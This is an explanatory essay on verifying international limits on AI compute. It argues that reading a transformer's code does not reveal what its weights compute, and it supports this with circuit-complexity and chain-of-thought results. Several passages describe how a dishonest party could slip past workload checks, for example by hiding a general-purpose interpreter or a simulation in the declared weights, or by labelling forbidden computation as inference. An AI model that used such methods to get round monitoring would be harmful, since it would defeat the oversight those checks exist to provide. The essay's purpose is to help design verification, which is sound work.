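# Approving "run this network" when a transformer's weights can hold any program

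## What someone is asked to approve when the request is to run a network

A neural network is a program with two parts. The first is code, a fairly short list of arithmetic steps that stays the same from one input to the next. This list is called the network's architecture. The second part is the weights, a very large collection of numbers stored in a file called a checkpoint. The code multiplies and adds these numbers, so replacing them changes what the program does even when the code stays the same.

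Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The code turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the code uses matrices of weights to score how well the earlier tokens match it, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. The feed-forward block works on each token's list separately. It multiplies the list by one matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero (newer models use a smoother function), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the code scores every token that could come next.

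A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces scores for a single next token. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the network again, repeating these steps in what is called the decoding loop. The amount of arithmetic in a forward pass depends on the architecture and the length of the input. The standard design needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, even when the weight is zero.

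Inference means running a network with its weights held fixed, while training changes the weights. After each forward pass, the training code measures the error, runs a backward pass to work out how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and a large model trains on trillions of tokens. The result is a program that nobody wrote, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give as a reason AI systems are hard to control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They explain that training produces no lines of code to debug, only hundreds of billions to trillions of weights that determine the system's behaviour.

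### Why anyone would check a workload

A workload check is a procedure for deciding whether a computation may run on AI chips. The person or device that applies it is called the approver. Most proposals for such checks come from people working on international agreements to slow or halt AI development, in which neither side trusts the other to keep its word.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits training by the number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must confirm that the training code uses only whitelisted techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval. (Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week.) Existing models may keep running,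 so the chips stay on, and monitors must first establish whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one.

The alternative is to turn the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as the last resort for states that do not trust chip monitoring. They would power down or disconnect the chips, let a rival's inspectors confirm it, and lose everything that inference was earning. This may be the only option at present. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy and that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres. David says they are not an expert, but the judgement fits specialists' estimates that most of these mechanisms will take years to develop.

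Chips attract this attention because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which can cross a border on a disk. Chips are physical objects and come from a handful of suppliers. Rules on high-end data-centre AI chips would also leave most computing alone, because those chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

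Proposals differ in how much they rely on advance approval. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven call for on-site inspectors and four would have an authority approve training runs before they start. In the most literal form of approval, every workload needs a regulator's signature, and the chip will not run without it.

### Approval by reading the code

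The simplest check is to read the code that chips are running, which needs no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors can do this to find out whether the chips are doing a large training run. They rate the method as medium in feasibility, one to two years away, and technically not very hard. Other mechanisms on their list, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (secure processors that sit beside AI chips and monitor or restrict them), need two to five years of development. They argue more generally that a party that lets inspectors in can do without much of the engineering. They also expect code reading to keep working if people change how they build AI, but don't expect this of methods tailored to today's language models.

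The drawbacks they list mostly concern secrecy. An AI developer's code is among the most sensitive things it owns, and a government might guard such code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that runs.

Even if both problems are solved, and the inspector is trustworthy, sees everything and sees the true code, the word "code" still creates a difficulty. Scher and Thiergart use it broadly to include the architecture and the weights, so an inspector under their scheme might well receive the checkpoint along with the source files. A competent programmer can read the source files, but the checkpoint is a list of billions of numbers. In practice, an inspector who "reads the code" reads the part that is the same for every model of that design.

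Another of their proposals has the same problem. An international authority would certify an operation, such as running inference with Llama 70B on a particular server, issue the low-level chip code for it, and restrict chips to running such code. Although the certificate specifies a model, the code takes the weights as input, so it will run any weights of the same shape unless something also ties it to one checkpoint.

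### One line of code, three programs

A very small network shows how much this leaves open. Its one line of code outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. The stored numbers are w1, w2 and the threshold t, which counts as a weight here. Real networks store the threshold with its sign reversed, as a "bias" that the code adds.

| x1 | x2 | Weights (1, 1), threshold 2: AND | Weights (1, 1), threshold 1: OR | Weights (−1, −1), threshold −1: NAND |
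|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, the line outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the second, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and with the third, it outputs 1 whenever the inputs are not both 1. Each time, the machine performs two multiplications, one addition and one comparison. An inspector can't distinguish the three cases by reading the line or counting the operations.

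NAND matters most of the three, because any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. Adding two binary digits a and b takes five NAND gates. Let m be NAND(a, b). Then NAND(NAND(a, m), NAND(b, m)) is the last digit of the sum, and NAND(m, m) is the carry. More NAND gates can be combined to add long numbers, then to multiply, and eventually to form the logic of a processor.

The wiring can go into the weights as well. In a layer of n such lines, each line reads the same n inputs, so the layer stores n × n weights. A weight of zero means there is no wire. A line with two weights of −1, zeros elsewhere and a threshold of −1 is a NAND gate on the two inputs with nonzero weights, while a line with a single weight of 1, zeros elsewhere and a threshold of 1 passes one input along unchanged. With d of these layers stacked, one fixed program can run any circuit of NAND gates that is at most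 n wide and d deep. If n is 1,000 and d is 100, each run takes 100 million multiplications and the circuit can have up to 100,000 gates. The program does the same multiplications whether the circuit sorts a list, encrypts a message or does nothing. An inspector can learn n and d from the code, which is useful because they limit the circuit's size, but can't learn which circuit the weights contain.

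Transformers need no special code to compute logic gates. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, then x1 + x2 − 1, with negative results set to zero, gives AND, and subtracting that from 1 gives NAND. A feed-forward block in its original form performs the same steps. It takes a weighted sum, sets negative results to zero, and takes another weighted sum. Limited numerical precision and the other operations in a layer complicate this in a real model, but the circuit still doesn't appear in the code, where an inspector could see it.

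### The comparison with an interpreter

Programmers have met this situation with interpreters, which are programs that run other programs given to them as data. Someone could read every line of the Python interpreter's source code, find nothing objectionable and approve it for use in a bank. The interpreter's code is the same whether it runs a script that prints a calendar or one that empties an account, so this approval would not cover every Python script that anyone might run there.

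A network is only partly like an interpreter. A Python script can loop indefinitely, whereas a forward pass ends after the last layer, which limits how much a single pass can compute, though the decoding loop raises that limit. A suspicious approver can ask for the script and read it, but reading a checkpoint is much harder. Most importantly, nearly all checkpoints come out of training and contain no program that anybody put there on purpose, so an approver who rejected every language model as a disguised processor would almost always be wrong. Still, in both cases, approving the code is not the same as approving what it will do with the data it loads.

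*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem using a "Prover", who wants to show that it kept the rules, and a "Verifier", who doubts it. A dishonest Prover might submit "training" code that does no training and simply copies in finished weights hidden in the data. The paper proposes requiring training code to have the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step. The Verifier would check that each update is a simple function of correctly computed gradients. This removes most of the freedom from the training code, but the forward pass still needs further scrutiny. The paper concludes that checks of data and code can strengthen other mechanisms but cannot complete any of the main tasks of verification alone.

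### What the approver wants to keep out

How much the gap matters depends on what the rule forbids. An approver may want to exclude a forbidden model, forbidden training, or computation that is not AI at all, and reading the code works better for detecting some of these than others.

Approving "run this network" works worst as a check against forbidden models, as the draft by Scher and colleagues shows. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using these models, since many of the weights are already public, but would make a new model of that kind illegal. Two checkpoints could therefore have the same architecture, code and number of operations per token, yet one could be permitted and the other banned because of when and how they were made.

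Other rules would define the forbidden model by its abilities. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Testing a network's behaviour can help show whether it exhibits such capabilities, but the bill also covers networks that behave harmlessly today and could easily be modified to exhibit them. The code gives no information about either condition. A rule may also restrict what people do with a permitted model, and then approving the weights would not be enough either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*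 (2026), for example, considers running classifiers over prompts and outputs to catch banned research.

Code reading works much better against forbidden training. Ordinary training needs a backward pass and a rule for updating the weights, and a programmer can look for both. If the code has neither and cannot write to the weights, it is not training a model in the usual way. A human reader may even do better here than an automatic filter, since Scher and Thiergart think blocking backward passes at the level of chip operations is unlikely to work because the mathematics is so similar to that of permitted work. Training also leaves physical traces. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training, in which many chips update a model in step, when someone hides it inside a declared inference workload. The remaining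 loophole is a network whose weights hold a general-purpose interpreter, which could in principle run a training algorithm too. Whether this is a practical risk depends on how slowly the algorithm would run.

AI chips can also run computation that is not AI, such as physics simulations or cryptocurrency mining. An agreement on AI may have no objection to these uses, but the Verifier still has to account for the chip time, or someone could hide AI work by labeling it as something else. A state might separately want to prevent the chips from being used for weapons design. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors who review code to be able to tell AI work from other work, which seems right for an ordinary simulation program.

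One option Baker and colleagues list for handling non-AI work is to let the Prover do the task with a neural network instead, so that the Verifier can treat it as an AI workload. This is a sensible convenience when the Prover is honest. But a dishonest Prover could use the same option to calculate weights that carry out a simulation, then declare the run as inference. The declaration would be true, because "inference" describes the form of a computation and puts hardly any limit on its purpose.

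### What has to be settled before a yes

Showing what ran and judging whether it was allowed are separate jobs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, keep them apart in their design for recording all traffic in and out of a data centre. A later replay can confirm that declared inputs give the recorded outputs, and whether the workload complied with the rules is a further stage, which they leave to others. Someone with a request on the desk needs an answer to both, and some answers depend on earlier ones:

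1. What exactly is the request? "Run this network" should name the code, the architecture and one particular set of weights (the declared weights), and say whether outputs go back in as inputs and for how long.
2. What does the rule exclude: certain models, training, non-AI computation, or some mixture of these?
3. What is the most that this code could do with any weights that fit into it, in one forward pass and with the decoding loop running?
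4. If the weights did hold an undeclared program, how much useful work could it get done in the chip time requested? A violation that would take a thousand years need not hold up an approval.
5. What can the approver find out about the declared weights, from inspecting them, from testing them and from the record of how they came about?
6. Will the declared weights be the ones that run, from the first token to the last? A hardware-backed workload certificate, in which the chip signs a record of what it loaded, is one proposed way to find out.

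## What a single forward pass can and cannot compute

A single forward pass of a transformer is not Turing-complete, meaning that it cannot carry out every computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. The pass ends after the last layer even if the problem needs more steps, so an 80-layer network applies the same 80 layers to easy and hard questions. Writers on AI often call transformers Turing-complete, but the early proofs assumed things that no chip offers, such as numbers of infinite precision, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022).

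People also underestimate what a single forward pass can compute. A single feed-forward block can compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, by computing AND and subtracting twice the result from x1 + x2. Yet sevdeawesome (2024), in *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, writes that one forward pass cannot encode an XOR gate. Computer scientists compare transformers with circuits to determine the actual limit.

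### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Depth corresponds to time, because gates that do not depend on one another's outputs can all run at once. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0 on the input 110011, which has four 1s. AND, OR and NOT are special cases of threshold gates.

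A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve using threshold gates, with the same maximum depth for every n and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n ("polynomial size"). These circuits can add, multiply and divide long numbers, and sort long lists.

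Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, every value the network computes, including the state it passes from layer to layer for each token, fits into c·log n bits, where c is a constant. That is enough to record a few positions in the text, but too little to copy a long text into one token's state. Practical transformers are even more restricted, because their precision does not grow with the input.

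The proof converts the network into a threshold circuit one layer at a time, using lookup tables. A function of c·log n bits has at most n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can compute it with one AND gate per input and one OR gate per output bit. Each AND gate outputs 1 only on its own input, and each OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that should set its bit to 1. Including the NOT gates at the start, this lookup table has depth 3 and polynomial size for any such function.

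Attention first scores how well each pair of positions matches. Each score depends on only two states, so a table can compute it, with one copy of the table for each pair. The circuit must then add up n scores. A table covering all n at once would be far too large, so this step needs threshold gates, which can add n short numbers in some constant depth s. A second table scales each state by its share of the total, another addition combines the results, and a third table computes the feed-forward block. One layer thus takes three tables, each of depth 3, and two additions, for a total depth of 9 + 2s. A network of d layers, with one more table to read in the tokens, has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth doesn't depend on the length of the input, so longer inputs make the circuit wider but not deeper.

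This circuit would be impractical to build. If a model's state for one token is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, a table of all possible states has 2^65,536 rows. The proof is about how the circuit's size grows with n, and ordinary arithmetic circuits would do the same work with far fewer gates.

The limit exists because each layer processes all positions at the same time, which also makes transformers efficient to train. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

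### Problems out of reach for long inputs

No log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a problem outside TC0 exactly at every input length. But most of the interesting problems are only conjectured to lie outside TC0.

| Problem | Question | Out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations | What is the net effect of a long list of shuffles of five objects? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
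| Graph connectivity | Does any path join two given points in a network? | TC0 ≠ L |
| Horn satisfiability | Is a set of facts and if-then rules free of contradiction? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability | Can any setting of the variables make a logical formula true? | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Permanent | In how many ways can n workers fill n jobs, given who can do which? | (no conjecture needed) |

NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and logarithmic depth. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory logarithmic in the input length, P those it can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Each class contains the ones before it, so TC0 ≠ NC1 is the strongest of the four conjectures and would imply the other three.

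The proof that a single forward pass cannot compute the permanent does not rely on a conjecture. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the bound to families of circuits that follow an especially simple pattern from one input length to the next, and Eric Allender had shown in 1999 that such families cannot compute the permanent. The conclusion applies to one network that serves all lengths, and it leaves open whether the permanent could be computed with a different network for each length.

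All four conjectures are unproved, and complexity theorists recently learned that a conjecture they had trusted since 1999 is false. The exponential-time hypothesis set a minimum running time for any satisfiability algorithm, and many other hardness results depended on it. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. A month later Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96%. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1, but an approver should treat a limit of this kind as well supported rather than certain.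 Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that "every possible set of weights" fails on certain problems. An approver who wants certainty about what no checkpoint could do would need a similar kind of proof.

### Composing 1,024 permutations

The permutation problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, so there are 120 possible shuffles. Suppose the input is a sequence of 1,024 shuffles and the network must compute their combined effect. The obvious method is to start with the first shuffle and apply the others in order. This takes 1,023 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before.

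Pairing is much faster. The network can group the shuffles in any way that keeps their order, so it can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. This leaves 512 shuffles, and each further round halves the number until one remains after ten rounds in total. The network still performs 1,023 combinations, but only the ten rounds have to happen one after another.

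In a transformer, attention can bring each shuffle to its partner's position, and a feed-forward block can look up the result in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. If each round takes one layer, a list of 1,024 shuffles needs 10 layers, a list of 2,048 needs 11, and a list of about a million needs 20. With this method, the depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

Larger tables reduce the number of rounds, and so the depth, but their size grows very steeply. Combining four shuffles at a time takes five rounds and a table of about 207 million entries. Combining 32 at a time takes only two rounds, but the table has more than 10^66 entries. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no method can keep both the number of rounds fixed and the size polynomial as the list grows. Shuffles of three or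 four objects are easier, because constant-depth shortcuts exist for them.

According to sevdeawesome's summary, Feng and colleagues showed that transformers of bounded depth likewise cannot directly evaluate nested arithmetic expressions unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Their result also assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Adding layers and blank tokens

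Since pairing needs only a logarithmic number of rounds, a few extra layers let a network handle much larger inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves this for graph connectivity. A network can first record which points are joined directly, then which are joined by a path of up to two links, then four, then eight. It finds the longer paths by checking whether two known paths meet at a midpoint, and each doubling takes two layers. The paper shows that d layers suffice for any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, or 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60.

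The network needs space as well as depth. Trying every midpoint for every pair among n points means holding n³ combinations, about a billion for 1,024 points. Designers can provide the space with padding tokens, which are blank tokens added to the input to give the network more positions to compute in. If each combination takes one token, 100 points fill a context window of a million tokens, though a 60-layer network is deep enough to handle far more points.

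*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares layers with rounds of messages among many computers working in parallel. Every known method for connectivity in sparse graphs appears to need a number of rounds that grows with log n, and researchers conjecture that none can do better. This conjecture is separate from the ones about TC0, but it also suggests that a cleverer method could not avoid the extra layers.

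*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth with a polynomial number of padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the network also repeats its layers about (log n)^k times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class solvable by threshold circuits of that depth. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as enlarging the workspace and repetition as adding sequential depth.

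*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows how to encode a circuit in such a network. Each gate gets its own token position. The position encodings also record which gates feed into which, so attention can average each gate's inputs, and the network then compares that average with the gate's threshold. Anyone with the circuit's description can calculate these encodings without training the network.

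Precision also affects what a forward pass can compute. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded transformers whose precision stays constant as inputs grow can solve only the problems in AC0, which is defined like TC0 but allows only AND, OR and NOT gates. AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority of n bits. If precision grows with the input, the transformers can solve the problems in TC0. The type of attention and the width make little difference, provided each token has enough memory to point to individual positions.

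### What fits when the input is bounded

Every limit so far applies to a fixed network whose inputs grow without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that transformers may solve these problems easily when n is small. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments consistent with this, including work in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs and other work in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew. Real networks have a finite context window, so an approver is always judging a network whose inputs are limited in length.

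A large enough network can hold any function on bounded inputs. The simplest way is to store a lookup table in one feed-forward block. To recognise the input 101, the block computes x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 and sets negative results to zero, which gives 1 on 101 and 0 on the other seven inputs. The block's second matrix writes out the stored answer. With one such row for every possible input, the block can reproduce any table. If inputs and outputs are 20 bits long, the table has about a million rows and takes about 42 million weights, fewer than many small language models have. At 30 bits it takes about 64 billion weights, and at 40 bits about 88 trillion, which is impractical.

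When a function has some structure, a circuit can compute it with far fewer parts than a lookup table. A table for adding two 64-bit numbers would have 2^128 rows, but a standard circuit does it with 576 NAND gates. If a program's input and running time are bounded, a programmer can unroll it into a circuit by giving every step its own gates, and a network with enough width and layers can hold that circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that evaluates threshold circuits written in its input, so even one forward pass can act as a limited interpreter.

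The subject of a computation tells an approver little about whether it fits in a single forward pass. In cryptography, for example, some methods encrypt each block of a file independently, so a longer file needs more copies of the same circuit side by side but no extra depth. Computing a cryptographic hash, then the hash of that hash, and so on a million times needs a million copies in a row, and nobody knows a shortcut. In a physics simulation, one time step can run in parallel for every point of a grid, but a thousand time steps normally have to run in order.

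### What layer count, width and precision tell an approver

Suppose the request is to run a network of the same shape as Llama 70B, with 80 layers, a state of 8,192 numbers per token and 16 bits per number. An approver can use these figures to calculate firm limits on one forward pass. The input goes through 160 blocks in sequence, two per layer, and each block performs only a few dependent stages of arithmetic. Between layers, each token's state holds 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. The 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so they cannot hold a program or table that needs more space than that even after compression. The pass takes about 140 billion operations per token, plus those for attention.

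These limits rule out some computations. A single pass through 160 blocks cannot compute a chain of a million hashes, or a long simulation whose steps depend on one another, unless somebody finds a shortcut. The approver should count a layer each time the code runs it, since a looped transformer can run ten stored layers a hundred times. The approver can also see from the code whether it adds padding tokens, which give a hidden program more room for computation.

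Low precision is less reassuring, because a network with 4-bit weights can still hold a logic circuit, whose gates need only weights such as −1, 0 and 1. Being in TC0 doesn't show that a network is safe either, because every function with a bounded input has a circuit of depth 3 if size doesn't matter. Nobody can tell from the layer count, width and precision whether the weights hold a language model, one step of a weapons simulation or a smaller network that the rule forbids.

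The limit on sequential steps is most useful when each input gets a single pass, as in an image classifier. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that the limit weakens when the software feeds outputs back in, and that how much it weakens depends on how many tokens the network writes before it answers.

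## What is added when the network's output is fed back to it

A network that generates 1,000 tokens in a decoding loop makes 1,000 forward passes in sequence. If the network has 80 layers, a calculation can go through 80,000 layers, so the layer count no longer limits the number of steps. But a result that has reached the last layer can return to the first only as a token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits.

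A chain of thought is the series of tokens that a model writes before its answer. In a trained language model these tokens are usually prose, but the code processes them only as symbols, and someone who chooses the weights can also choose what the symbols mean. In most of the proofs below, each token records one step of a simple machine.

### A Turing machine in the decoding loop

A Turing machine is the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that stands on one cell at a time, and a current state from a short fixed list. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state. The rule gives the symbol to write, the next state and the head's move (left, right or none). The machine stops when it enters a halting state. Its tape never runs out,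 and with the right rules it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Adding 1 to a binary number takes a single working state, "carry", and the head starts on the last digit. If the head reads 1, the machine writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. On the input 1011, which is eleven, this takes three steps:

| Step | Head on cell | Reads | Writes | New state | Move | Tape afterwards |
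|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | carry | left | 1010 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | carry | left | 1000 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | halt | none | 1100 |

The result is 1100, which is twelve in binary. To run this machine in a decoding loop, the network outputs one token per step, containing the new state, the symbol written and the move. The three tokens are (carry, 0, left), (carry, 0, left) and (halt, 1, none).

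The network cannot erase or change earlier tokens, so after the input it writes a log of changes instead of the updated tape. On each pass, it works out what it needs from that log. Before the third step, the latest token gives the state, "carry". The head's position is its starting cell plus the sum of the moves so far, 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. To find the symbol on cell 2, the network looks for the latest token that records a write to that cell. There is none, so it uses the second digit of the input, which is 0. A feed-forward block then looks up the rule for "carry" and 0.

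After the halt, the network uses the same lookup to write out the answer, one digit per pass. Cell 1 still holds the 1 from the input, because no token wrote to it. Cell 2 holds the 1 from the third token, cell 3 holds the 0 from the second, and cell 4 holds the 0 from the first. The whole calculation takes seven tokens.

Attention does the looking up, but it computes averages and not sums. If it gives equal weight to all the earlier tokens, it returns the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens. Tokens at different places in the text divide by different numbers, which makes their cell numbers hard to compare. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. Token i stores its cell number x as x/i, together with 1/i. Once the network rescales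 the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length 1, the list no longer depends on i. The match score between the lists for cells q and k is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 when q = k and less than 1 otherwise. Attention can therefore pick out the tokens that wrote to the right cell, and an extra term makes it prefer the latest one. (Restricting attention to two dimensions can make the search much faster.)

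The scores for neighbouring cells are very close. Cells 2 and 3 have a match score of 0.990, but cells 64 and 65 have a score of about 0.99999997, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network would confuse them. Longer runs need more precise numbers or a different method of lookup, and much of the later work is about avoiding this requirement.

### How power grows with the number of tokens

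Many later proofs build on one that Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published in 2021. Their network also writes one token per machine step, but the proof makes two assumptions that real models don't meet. The first is hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best-matching token, or splits it equally between tokens that tie. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight however badly it matches. The second is unlimited precision, which *Big Bird* (2020) calls unrealistic but necessary, since otherwise a transformer has only a finite number of states. For a run of known length, t steps, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) estimates that the construction needs only a number of bits proportional to log t.

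Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the proof to the decoder-only design of current language models and assumed logarithmic precision from the start. They kept a form of hard attention. Their simulation also requires that no token attends to itself and that layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of a token's state, both of which are small departures from the standard design.

They also measured how power grows with the number of tokens. Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that some fixed transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on inputs of n tokens. TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE(s(n)) those it can solve with about s(n) cells. Then

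TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

and, ignoring logarithmic factors, CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The first inclusion follows from the simulation above. The other two follow from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. The transformer makes n + t(n) passes, and each compares its token with up to n + t(n) others, so the time grows with the square of n + t(n). The machine needs only enough space to store the tokens written so far, plus a little for scratch work.

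| Tokens written for an input of length n | What such networks can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, and nobody has identified one that the extra tokens help with |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can (a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory), and everything a Turing machine can in about n steps |
| About n² | Also whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way links |
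| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A single forward pass needed ten layers for the list of 1,024 shuffles, and would need more for a longer list. When its output is fed back to it, a network of fixed depth can work through the list from the start, writing the running result as a token after each shuffle. The number of tokens grows linearly with the length of the list, so this list takes about a thousand tokens and a list of a million shuffles takes about a million.

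*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers of fixed depth and bounded precision can also compute any circuit of polynomial size if they write polynomially many tokens. The number of tokens corresponds to the number of gates, however deep the circuit is. The circuit's description again goes into the position encodings, which tell the network where each token stands, so each input length needs its own encodings.

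Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that however many tokens an approver allows, a sufficiently larger allowance would let transformers solve more problems. For any reasonable r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers that write about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve problems that transformers writing about r(n) tokens cannot. Even an increase from n to n^1.01 tokens is enough. Unlike the limits on a single pass, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. It uses a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. If t and t⁹ tokens gave transformers the same power, the inclusions above would give Turing machines the same power in t³ steps as in t⁹, which contradicts the theorem. Le and colleagues then narrow the gap between t and t⁹ by adding blank symbols to the input.

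### Fixed size, softmax attention and rounding

In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the precision grows with the length of the run, and the context window has to hold the whole log. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids both requirements by simulating a machine whose memory is a queue. At each step, the machine takes the symbol at the front, applies a rule and adds a symbol at the back. A context window works as a queue if the oldest token drops out whenever a new one arrives. Each token holds a symbol and a state. The transformer needs only one layer, in which a single attention head fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and a feed-forward block applies the rule.

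A queue machine can imitate a Turing machine by storing the tape in a circle. Moving the head left may mean going almost the whole way round, so each step can take as many tokens as the tape has cells, but the window only has to be as long as the tape. Li and Wang prove that a transformer of constant size with a window of about s(n) tokens solves exactly the problems in SPACE(s(n)), if there is no limit on how many tokens it writes. Only the position encoding has to change for a longer window, and a formula gives the change. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), their follow-up, reduces the number of tokens per machine step to about s(n)^c, where c can be as small as one likes if the network has enough heads and layers. With a million cells and c = 0.1, that is about 4 tokens per step, ignoring constant factors, compared with up to a million before.

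Both of these proofs still use hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention, which avoids lookups. Softmax attention is poor at finding one exact token in a long text but good at counting, because an even average over all tokens gives the share of a given kind. So the proof simulates a counter machine, which has a few whole numbers in place of a tape and can raise them, lower them or compare them with zero. To check whether a text contains an even number of a's, such a machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from their count to see whether it reaches zero. The network writes one token per subtraction and computes the counter as the number of a's minus twice the number of those tokens. For six a's, it writes three subtraction tokens, finds that the counter is zero and accepts.

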